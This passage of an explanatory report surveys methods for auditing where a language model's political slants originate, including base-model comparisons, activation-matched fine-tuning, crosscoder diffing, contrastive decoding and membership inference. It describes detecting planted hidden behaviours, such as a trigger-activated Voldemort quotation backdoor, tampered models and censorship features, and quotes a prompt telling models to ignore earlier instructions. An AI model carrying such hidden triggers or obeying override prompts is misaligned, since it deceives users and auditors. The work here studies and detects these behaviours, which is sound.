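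A second round of fine-tuning brought every copy to an even split when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced answers left the copies' preferences close to where they had started, and copies with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Some training sequences also used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another. In those sequences, no mix of answers could bring certain copies back to an even split.

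In the invented example, the gap could have stayed near 12 points because post-training was too weak to change it, or because strong post-training added a slant of its own. Liu and colleagues instilled preferences through fine-tuning, so their results show how training stages interact but don't measure how well a model retains what it learned from its pretraining corpus.

An auditor with the weights of both base models can also fine-tune them identically. If the gap remains, the difference between the base models is enough to produce a gap in the assistants. Christian and colleagues did something similar when they trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference data. But developers usually keep their post-training data secret, so the auditor can't recreate the actual assistant.

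### "Pre-train locked" values

Without a base model, an auditor might try to infer a slant's origin from how hard it is to remove. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed a diagnosis of this kind in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026). They scored models on ten values from a well-known psychological scheme, including power, tradition and security. For each value, they tried to change the score with a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning or DPO, going from the least to the most resource-intensive method. They generally recommended the first method that moved the score by more than a set threshold. If none did, they called the value "pre-train locked" and recommended further pretraining on selected text.

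Zhang and colleagues applied this to two small assistants, which gave 20 cases, and labelled only one as locked, tradition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt had moved its score by 0.19, reasoning by 0.14, fine-tuning by 0.23 and DPO by 0.09. Whether that counts as locked depends on the threshold, which their other classifications imply was about 0.25 in the main experiment but about 0.2 in the validation experiment. By the lower threshold, fine-tuning had worked. They count the case as confirmed, but their validation results don't include fine-tuning. They also report no results for further pretraining on this value, which is the remedy they recommend, so there is no evidence that it would have worked.

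Even with a better threshold, an auditor could not conclude that a preference came from pretraining because it resisted attempts to change it. The preferences in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from fine-tuning, yet some resisted both DPO and GRPO. An auditor who had tried only those two methods would have wrongly attributed them to pretraining. A second round of fine-tuning would have exposed the mistake in that experiment, but in general a failed attempt may mean only that the auditor used too little data or the wrong kind. Nor can an auditor rule out pretraining because a slant is easy to change, since a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning may be enough to change one that came from the corpus.

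A model's resistance to prompts reflects some of its training history, but that history is hard to infer from the resistance. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favoured Democrats after two stages of training, telling each to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. This prompt flipped 39% of Democratic answers when the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% when it had already made the model favour Democrats, and only 2% when it had made the model favour Republicans. The most resistant preference was therefore one that the second stage had created by reversing an earlier preference, so an auditor who assumed that resistant preferences are old ones would have reached the wrong conclusion.

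### Comparing activations

With white-box access to both versions, an auditor can also look for places where the assistant processes text differently from its base model. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, introduced, does this without a list of suspect topics. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes in each of its layers as it processes a prompt. The procedure has five steps:

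1. The auditor picks the suspect model and an anchor, a public model presumed clean. For this purpose the anchor is the suspect's own base model.
2. The suspect processes about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, and the auditor records its activations at the end of each prompt.
3. The auditor fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce those activations, minimising Σ ‖h(anchor) − h(suspect)‖² over all layers and prompts, where h stands for the activations in a layer.
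4. Both models process a separate, broad collection of prompts, and the auditor measures the distance that remains between their activations. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each.
5. The auditor ranks the groups by distance and examines those at the top.

The method relies on the hidden behaviour being rare. The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary processing from ordinary prompts, but it cannot learn a behaviour that those prompts never trigger, so the two models still differ widely on prompts related to that behaviour. The researchers checked this with behaviours they had planted. They trained one model to recite quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotations, but they still scored about six standard deviations above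 the average.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model, with its base version as the anchor. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first of the 518 groups, about four standard deviations above the average. When they repeated the procedure on a base and chat pair from Llama 2, the same group scored below average. A DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal than Qwen.

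The Qwen result suggests that the behaviour came from post-training. An anchor that starts as the base model already has what that model learned from the corpus, so a slant that post-training didn't change should produce little or no distance. Haselhorst and colleagues decline to conclude that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, because comparing a base model with its assistant can't distinguish intended effects of post-training from unintended ones. But a figure caption in their appendix describes the finding as "deliberately post-trained censorship", which is a stronger claim than the experiment can support.

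An auditor concerned with the corpus would look for an assistant that is clearly slanted on a topic where the two versions' activations match. That would be only weak evidence that the slant came from pretraining. If the slant also shows up on ordinary prompts, the anchor learns it in the third step and the distance disappears, even if post-training caused the slant. This could happen with a slant on immigration, which users often ask about.

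An auditor could instead use another developer's model as the anchor, so that slants from the corpus might show up too. The researchers tried a Llama anchor on two Qwen models with planted behaviours. They still detected both, but the scores fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and few or no relevant groups ranked in the top ten. Differences in architecture and in unrelated parts of the two corpora would also add to the distance. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

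### Missing and misleading base versions

Auditors often have no base version to test. Several developers publish base versions of some of their open models, and studies from late 2026 use the same few: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The base models in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and most belong to older generations. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 106 models, 23 of them closed, but their comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions came from the open Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. If an assistant is available only through an app or a paid interface, an auditor can compare it with other companies' assistants, but that comparison doesn't show which stage of training its values came from.

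Of the three model families that Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 had intermediate versions and post-training data available. Its main pretraining used 90% of the computing power that went into the base model, and midtraining used the other 10%. An auditor can test the model between these stages. Most developers don't release a version from between them, so even a sound comparison can show only that a slant arose before post-training, not whether it came from the web crawl or from a small midtraining set.

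Midtraining can also contain assistant-style data, such as questions with model-written answers. The base model then already has some of the habits that post-training usually teaches, and anyone comparing the two models will attribute those habits to the corpus. In a sense that is correct, because the developer chose the text, but a slant in the answers may have come from the post-training of the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues had politically slanted Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, including one of school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the slant in every combination tested, although the training text contained no opinion questions. If the same happens in midtraining, where such answers would be a small part of the text, a slant could pass from one generation of a company's models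 to the next.

The published base model may not be the one from which the developer built the assistant. The developer might have used an earlier version or a separate training run, or lightly fine-tuned the base model before releasing it. Haselhorst and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they audited two tampered Llama 2 models against the official chat version, which has the same base model but is not the model they were built from. Requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks ranked highest in the comparison. The researchers thought this pattern was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they had no formal way to separate tampering from normal differences in how two assistants refuse. An auditor with both sets of weights can check whether they are similar enough to share an origin, but needs the developer's records to confirm that post-training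 started from the published version.

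## Comparing models from different developers

Comparing an assistant with its base version can suggest that a slant arose before post-training, but it can't show whether the base model's slant is unusual. Because no corpus is neutral, judging whether 62 answers out of 100 against rent control is high requires asking other developers' base models the same questions.

### Choosing reference models

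An ideal reference model would differ from the target only in the suspected curation. Since nobody has one, the auditor looks for several models that come close.

The models being compared should have been trained on text from about the same period. Argentina repealed its rent law in December 2023, and commentators have argued over the results ever since. A corpus that ends in 2022 contains none of that debate, so a model trained on it may appear more favorable to rent control than a newer model, even if neither developer considered the subject when choosing its data.

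The language mix matters because each country has its own debate. A large body of German training text, for example, will include many articles about the *Mietpreisbremse*, Germany's cap on rents in new leases. But an auditor can match languages too closely. The best match for a Chinese model is usually another Chinese model, whose developer works under the same censorship rules, so comparing the two will not reveal what both avoid.

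Size can affect how strongly a preference shows, as it did when Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma.

If a reference model's training data is open, the auditor can also check how it treats the suspect topic. Ceron and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their data is open and overlaps as little as possible. Open models often share data. OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin, so adding those two would partly count the same text again. But the largest of the three chosen models has 12 billion parameters, so an auditor who wants references closer in size to a frontier model has to use models whose training data is secret.

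### Political content in open corpora

Ceron and colleagues' data gives a first idea of the normal range. They drew random samples of about 470,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 175,000 to 195,000 from each of the other pretraining and midtraining corpora, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

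| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

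The true skew may be larger. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it classified many of the rest as neutral. It did better on web documents, identifying 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

A separate classifier recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance on that policy is

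(S − O) / (S + O)

All the corpora leaned the same way on every issue, and the stances of the pretraining and midtraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's broad political orientation.

That conclusion applies to ordinary curation. The developers of these corpora selected text mainly for quality and variety, so the similarity doesn't show that a developer who tried to change the politics would fail. A correlation also ignores the strength of a stance. A corpus with stances of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3 on three issues correlates perfectly with one that has 0.4, 0.8 and −0.6, although the second's stances are twice as strong. Some of the real corpora had a stance about twice as strong as others on liberal economic policy, the category closest to rent control.

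The base models' stances broadly matched those in their corpora. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a corpus's stances and its model's stances was 0.92 for OLMo 3's main corpus and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. These figures show that the lean existed before post-training, but they are weak evidence that each model learned it from its own corpus, because the corpora are so similar that OLMo's answers would probably correlate almost as well with Falcon's data.

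Pythia was also the only model that leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy, although its corpus leans against such policy. Since Pythia often gave unusable answers, this may be mostly measurement error. An auditor who included Pythia in the reference set would make the normal range look wider than it is.

### From a normal range to a test

A null distribution describes the results to expect when the suspected effect is absent. An auditor can approximate one by putting the same questions to several reference models and measuring how much their scores differ. If the target model's score falls far outside that spread, ordinary differences between developers are less likely to explain it.

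Take again the invented base model that opposed rent control in 62 answers out of 100, against 50 for its one reference model. The gap's confidence interval ran from 8 to 16 points. Now suppose the auditor tests six reference models, which score 43, 47, 49, 51, 54 and 56. Their mean is still 50, and their standard deviation, s, is 4.7. If such scores follow a bell curve, 95% of new models should fall within

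mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of reference models and t, which depends on k, is 2.57 for six. The range runs from 37 to 63, so the target's 62 is within it. The earlier confidence interval allowed only for chance variation in the answers. This one also allows for the differences among developers, and asking more questions won't make those go away.

An auditor who doesn't want to assume a bell curve can rank the models instead. If the target is no different in kind from k reference models, the chance that it ranks as the most opposed to rent control is 1/(k + 1). Reaching the conventional 5% level therefore takes 19 reference models, and few auditors will find 19 suitable base models that don't share much of their data. It may help more to score each model on the difference between rent control and the control topics, which removes its developer's general lean and should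 narrow the range of scores.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) provides a real example, though it tested finished models, most of them assistants. It scored eight models on political role-play scenarios, from −100 for the most conservative answers to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, and its answers varied so much across the 20 scenarios that this average did not differ significantly from zero. But an auditor would compare Grok with the other models, and the 95% confidence interval around its average, about −22 to 7, is well below all seven of their scores. Even so, the chance that a particular one of eight similar models would come out as the most conservative is 1 in 8, so the ranking alone proves little. The result also doesn't identify a training stage as the cause, since post-training or a system prompt could have produced it.

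### Looking for differences without a list of topics

A questionnaire can detect only the slants its author thought to ask about. Model diffing looks for differences between two models without needing a topic chosen in advance.

The simplest version needs only black-box access. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. The language model then summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables", and the researchers tested these hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found an undocumented rise in the use of tables. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of one version's answers and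 13.9% of the other's.

The method failed on a subtler difference. The researchers compared a Gemma model with a version fine-tuned to assume its user was female. The method detected that the fine-tuned version's answers were shorter and worse, but missed the assumption, which the fine-tuned version never stated in its answers to these prompts. The method could miss a slant on rent control in the same way, since few users in a general sample ask about housing policy. The auditor could add prompts on housing, but only if they already suspected the topic. Kempf and colleagues also compared only versions of the same model. Models from different developers differ in many more ways, and the method would have to pick out a political slant from among those differences.

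### How crosscoders work

An auditor with white-box access can compare activations, but models from different developers represent information differently. The thousandth number in a layer of Llama doesn't correspond to the thousandth number in a layer of Qwen.

Researchers often assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, called a feature. When the text concerns Taiwan, for example, the activations move some distance along a Taiwan direction. A crosscoder is a small neural network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder tries to rebuild both sets of activations from the same short list of active features:

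x(A) ≈ Σ f(i) · a(i)  and  x(B) ≈ Σ f(i) · b(i)

Here x(A) and x(B) are the two models' activations at the same point in the text, f(i) is how strongly feature i is active there, and a(i) and b(i) are that feature's directions in the two models. If a feature helps reconstruct A's activations but contributes almost nothing to B's, b(i) is close to zero and the feature may exist only in A.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss features that exist in only one model, because training rewards it for reducing the error in both models at once and shared features do that more efficiently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features for model A alone and 5% for model B alone, with the rest shared. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the ordinary version to a bilingual dictionary that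 translates the French word *dépaysement* imperfectly as "disorientation", and the new version to one with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

But the reserved sections are the same size no matter how similar the two models are, so a feature's presence in one of these sections is only a lead that the researcher has to check.

### What the comparison found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. Claude then described each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly.

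Qwen's section contained a feature the researchers called Chinese Communist Party alignment, along with narrower ones on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's section had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS's had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright one.

The researchers checked the features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the party-alignment feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying the American feature made Llama assert that the United States was superior, while suppressing it had no clear effect. Across 30 prompts for each feature,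 steering had almost no effect in the other model. Llama's unsteered answer in the paper's main example was balanced, however, so a feature can exist without producing a slant that users would notice.

Another check used a separately trained linear map to carry each feature over to the other model. The researchers steered both models and had Claude rate how differently they behaved, from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different). All the main features scored 5, but so did a Llama feature for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen feature for Django, a web programming framework. Both models presumably know about hiking and Django, so a top score may mean only that the models represent a subject differently.

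The overall error rate on real models is unknown because nobody knows the correct list of differences. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the concepts unique to one model than the ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false alarms. The Llama–Qwen comparison also produced many doubtful results. The two reserved sections held about 9,300 features that Claude could describe reliably, and Claude flagged 602 of them as worth examining. Most of the 602 concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's section. The researchers presented five political features with a clear effect.

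Repeated runs of the method found different features. Over five runs with different settings or random starting points, the party-alignment feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong features appeared only twice each. The party-alignment feature appears in all five runs only if matches are counted loosely, since its descriptions ranged from the persecution of Chinese activists to authoritarian governments in general. An auditor who runs the method once therefore can't treat a missing feature as evidence that the models agree.

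### Why a unique feature does not point to pretraining

All four models had been through post-training, the stage at which assistants usually learn to refuse requests. The party-alignment and copyright features both control refusals. Anthropic states that the method "does not determine their origin", so the features could come from a deliberate training decision or be an unintended effect of the data.

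Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a party-alignment feature in their DeepSeek comparison, which they describe as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on answers from its own larger R1 model, so its feature and Qwen's could both come from that base model. The features could also have arisen separately, if each company trained its assistant to avoid the same subjects.

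Running the crosscoder on the Llama and Qwen base models would rule out post-training as a direct cause of any differences it finds. A feature unique to one base model could still reflect that model's architecture, its language mix or chance differences in the crawled data, rather than deliberate curation.

### Methods that need an earlier model

Diffing works much better when the auditor has the model from just before the suspected change. Contrastive decoding diffing, which Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, can recover specific facts that someone taught a model through fine-tuning. It needs token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and from the version before fine-tuning. The auditor gives both a nearly empty opening, such as "The" or "In", and chooses each next token by the score

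(1 + β) · log p(after) − β · log p(before)

With β = 1, the usual setting, this ranks tokens by p(after)² / p(before). Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "first" a probability of 0.05 and "Kansas" 0.02, while the earlier model gave them 0.05 and 0.001. Sampling from the fine-tuned model alone would produce "first" more often, but the formula gives "first" a score of 0.05 and "Kansas" 0.4. The generated text therefore favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. A further rule excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the fine-tuned model.

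Brzozowski and colleagues tested this method on 20 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had learned false claims about one subject, such as a drug approval or Roman concrete, from synthetic documents. A grader scored the recovered content from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. Another method, which requires access to the model weights, averaged 2.4 overall.

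Related methods also need two versions of the same model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses an equivalent formula to bring out rare unwanted behaviour, and this formula requires the model from before post-training. Stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, also requires the datasets that produced the two versions.

When values come from curated pretraining data, there is usually no earlier model without them to compare against. Pretraining starts from random weights, and a random model gives every token roughly the same probability, so subtracting its predictions would only exaggerate the finished model's existing preferences. If the developer filtered the corpus from the start, a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining doesn't help either, because it was trained on the same filtered text. If the curated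 text was added in midtraining, the comparison is possible as long as the developer releases a checkpoint from just before then.

An auditor might try another developer's base model as the "before" model. But the formula works token by token, and developers often divide words into tokens differently. Even with matching tokens, the subtraction would bring out every difference between the two corpora. The fine-tuned models in the experiment were trained on documents about a single subject, whereas rent control made up only 0.022% of the corpus in the upsampling example at the start. Text that begins with "The" would be far more likely to reveal differences in formatting, dates or source code than differences about rent control.

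### Shared data, borrowed answers and common slants

Developers draw on many of the same web pages. This overlap does little harm when the target model and the reference models share the pages equally, because the shared text moves all their scores together. But if the references resemble one another more than they resemble the target, the comparison misleads the auditor. Six reference models built on nearly the same corpus will have similar scores, and a target trained on an independently assembled corpus will look suspicious merely for being different. Ceron and colleagues avoided shared datasets, but datasets with different names can still contain copies of the same pages.

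A slant can also pass from one developer's model to another's through distillation, which is training a model on another model's output. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B described itself as a language model "trained by OpenAI". That could come from distillation or from ChatGPT transcripts people had posted on the web.

Brzozowski and colleagues traced a clearer case. Their method kept producing a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who studied cakes in one model and Roman concrete in another. Claude had written the fine-tuning documents and reused her across unrelated subjects, so she ended up in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. In four of the five document sets, she appeared in between 25% and 56% of the documents. She appeared in only 0.5% of the documents about cakes, but in 49% of the text the method generated. How often something appears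 in such output is therefore a poor guide to how common it was in the training data.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with politically slanted models suggest that political views could spread in the same way. A comparison may miss a political slant if the target and the reference models all learned it from one chatbot's answers. It may also detect a slant that only the target learned this way, even though the target's developer never chose it.

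Comparing models can't reveal a slant that all of them share. On *PoliticsBench*, a model scoring 30 looks normal, although it is well to the left of the scale's midpoint. Grok was the outlier, yet its average was closer to zero than any other model's. An audit could therefore fail a developer that curated a corpus to make its model more balanced, but pass a developer whose model has the typical left lean. The auditor can also compare the model with a public opinion survey, but a survey shows what people think, not what a model would have learned from the web without the suspected curation.

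## Testing whether particular texts were in the corpus

An auditor can look for traces of the texts that might have shaped a model's opinions, instead of comparing those opinions with other models'. Suppose the auditor suspects that a developer trained its model on a think tank's 400 essays against rent control. Membership inference can test each essay, because training on a document makes a model slightly better at predicting it. Most membership inference methods need grey-box access. Researchers call documents in the training data members and all others non-members.

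### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the document's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts it on average:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(x(t) | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and x(t) is the token at position t. A low loss suggests that a text was in the corpus, but some text is easy for any model to predict. A standard tenancy agreement that was not in the corpus will usually have a lower loss than an eccentric pamphlet that was.

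Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, ignores the easy tokens. It averages the log-probability over S, the K% of tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ log p(x(t) | earlier tokens), for t in S

K is usually 20. The idea is that an unseen document tends to contain a few words that are very improbable under the model, and that training on the document raises their probability. In a ten-token text, the method picks out the two least probable tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the score is −6.2. If training on the text raises those probabilities to 0.003 and 0.01, the score rises to −5.2. But the auditor sees only one of these scores and has to judge whether it is unusually high.

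A later version, Min-K%++, takes account of how predictable each position was. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives its score for a single token as

(log p(x(t) | earlier tokens) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. A probability of 1% is ordinary after "She grew up in", where hundreds of place names could follow, but very low after "the United States of".

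### Calibrating with other models

An auditor can use a reference model that has not seen the document to estimate how hard the document is to predict. The auditor subtracts the document's average log-probability under the reference model from its average under the target model. A tenancy agreement that both models predict easily then scores close to zero. A suitable reference model is hard to find, because another developer's model may well have been trained on the same essays.

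The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester trains some on data that includes the document and others on data that leaves it out, and records the document's loss under each. The tester then fits a normal curve to each group of losses and calculates

Λ(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x))

where L(x) is the loss under the target model. Suppose the losses average 2.8 for models that saw the document and 3.0 for models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A target loss of 2.85 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the document was in the training data. A cheaper "offline" version, described in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), trains only models without the document and measures how unusual the target's result would be among them.

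### Early successes and what explained them

The paper that introduced Min-K% reported a promising average AUC of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles. It used articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. But articles from different periods cover different events, so a test could separate the two groups without detecting any effect of training.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) checked this with Pythia, whose developers had randomly split its corpus, the Pile, into training and validation sets. On Wikipedia text from these two sets, the AUC of Min-K% fell to about 0.5, which is chance. The researchers then replaced the older Wikipedia articles in the original test with validation text. The AUC was still about 0.7, although Pythia had trained on neither this text nor the newer articles.

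Duan and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the language model beat the best published attacks on several such benchmarks. Any audit that compares older suspect texts with newer texts has the same flaw. For example, essays on rent control from 2026 will mention laws and court cases that essays from 2021 could not.

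### How well stronger tests work

These failures could mean that the methods were too weak or that pretraining leaves too little trace of a single document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of a public web corpus and ran LiRA with 128 reference models. For models trained in a single pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, every AUC was above chance. The highest was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553.

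The test did better when training departed from normal practice. Training a 140-million-parameter model on the same data for ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. But even LiRA's most confident results contained many errors. In one experiment, where half the documents in the pool were members, 287 of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be members were non-members.

An outside auditor could not repeat this on a commercial model, since it would mean training more than a hundred comparable models on a corpus the auditor can't see. It is also unclear how the results extend to larger models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data was fixed, but they found no steady trend when they increased the data along with the model size.

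*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to real training conditions. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published its data, data order and training recipe. They reran its midtraining of 50 billion tokens, replacing about 0.2% of the training slots with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, using a coin flip to choose which document in each pair went into training. The developer's original model was a near-perfect reference model because it had been trained on the same data in the same order, except for the replacements.

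The main comparison covered 4,832 pairs of documents. A single appearance in the corpus made each token of a document about 2% more probable on average, compared with its unused partner. The table shows how well the tests detected this difference.

| Test | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, no reference model | 0.519 | – |
| Min-K%, no reference model | 0.527 | – |
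| Min-K%++, no reference model | 0.559 | – |
| Reference: published model from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| Reference: same recipe and data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Reference: near-identical run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection, at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate. The test did poorly on single documents, even with the best reference. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of those used in training. If one document in 500 had been used in training, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

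Some kinds of text are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Both had gained about the same amount of probability, but the papers' scores varied much more.

After the researchers put both models through the developer's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. An auditor who has only the post-trained assistant can therefore still test whether particular documents were in the pretraining data, provided the reference model has had the same post-training.

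### Two newer methods

Two methods from 2025 and 2026 have much better reported results, but mainly on fine-tuning data or on groups of documents that differ in ways other than whether the model was trained on them.

The n-gram coverage method needs only black-box access. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first half of a document and sampled 50 or 100 continuations. They measured how much of the real second half was made up of word sequences that also appeared in each continuation, and kept the highest score.

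Hallinan and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles split by date and got an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4. The AUC fell to 0.57 when they compared older and newer versions of the same articles. On pretraining data with better-matched non-members, it was 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia and 0.52 to 0.54 for OLMo. On fine-tuning data, it was 0.72 to 0.86, but the non-members came from instruction datasets that the developer had considered and left out, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

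The error-position method compares a fine-tuned model with its base version. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. At each one, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the log-probability of the correct token. The score is

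EZ(x) = P / N

where P is the sum of the upward movements and N the sum of the downward ones. A high score suggests membership, because training on a document pushes its tokens up even when the model still guesses wrong. For a small model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method caught 66% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

Ilić and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and trained most of them for several passes on the same small dataset. On another dataset, the detection rate fell from 83% to 1.5% when they fine-tuned GPT-2 by training a small set of added weights instead of changing all the model's original weights. Like contrastive decoding, the method requires a model from before the suspect training, so it can't test for text used throughout pretraining. Nobody has reported trying it on midtraining data.

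### Pooling many documents

To see why dataset inference can succeed where a test of one document fails, suppose the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, with the members' average higher by d standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of about 0.18. For one document, such a shift is useless. But if the auditor compares the average score of n suspect documents with the average of n unseen ones, the expected test statistic is

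z = d · √(n/2)

With 400 essays and 400 matched non-members, z is 0.18 × √200, or about 2.5. A value at least this high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The number of documents needed rises quickly as the signal weakens. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527 in the OLMo experiment, and at that level the auditor would need about 1,360 documents on each side to reach a z of 2.5.

Suppose instead the developer never used the essays, but they are slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts, again by 0.18 standard deviations. The expected z is still 2.5. Using four times as many documents doubles it to 5, so a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion, that the developer used the essays, look more certain.

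The OLMo experiment shows how large such a mismatch can be. Most of the added text was scientific papers from arXiv, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. The tokens in these unseen papers became about 4% more probable, a larger change than the 2% that came from including a paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

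The standard procedure for dataset inference comes from Maini and colleagues. An author supplies published texts that a developer may have used, along with similar unpublished texts, such as drafts. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Divide both sets into two parts.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for every text in the first parts.
3. Fit a linear regression that learns which scores best separate published from unpublished text.
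4. Apply the regression to the second parts and use a t-test to check whether the averages differ.

The procedure uses a regression because no single score worked on every kind of text. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts, 1,000 validation texts and a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared two sets of validation text. But the Pile was split at random, which ensured that the training and validation texts were closely matched. With real drafts, the regression would also learn to use any difference in polish or style.

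Two versions of dataset inference work without token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and checks how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model has already trained on the collection. This requires a company to let customers fine-tune its model. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) works from text output but can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection, which could easily happen if a quality filter discarded the rest.

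### Why a positive result is not proof

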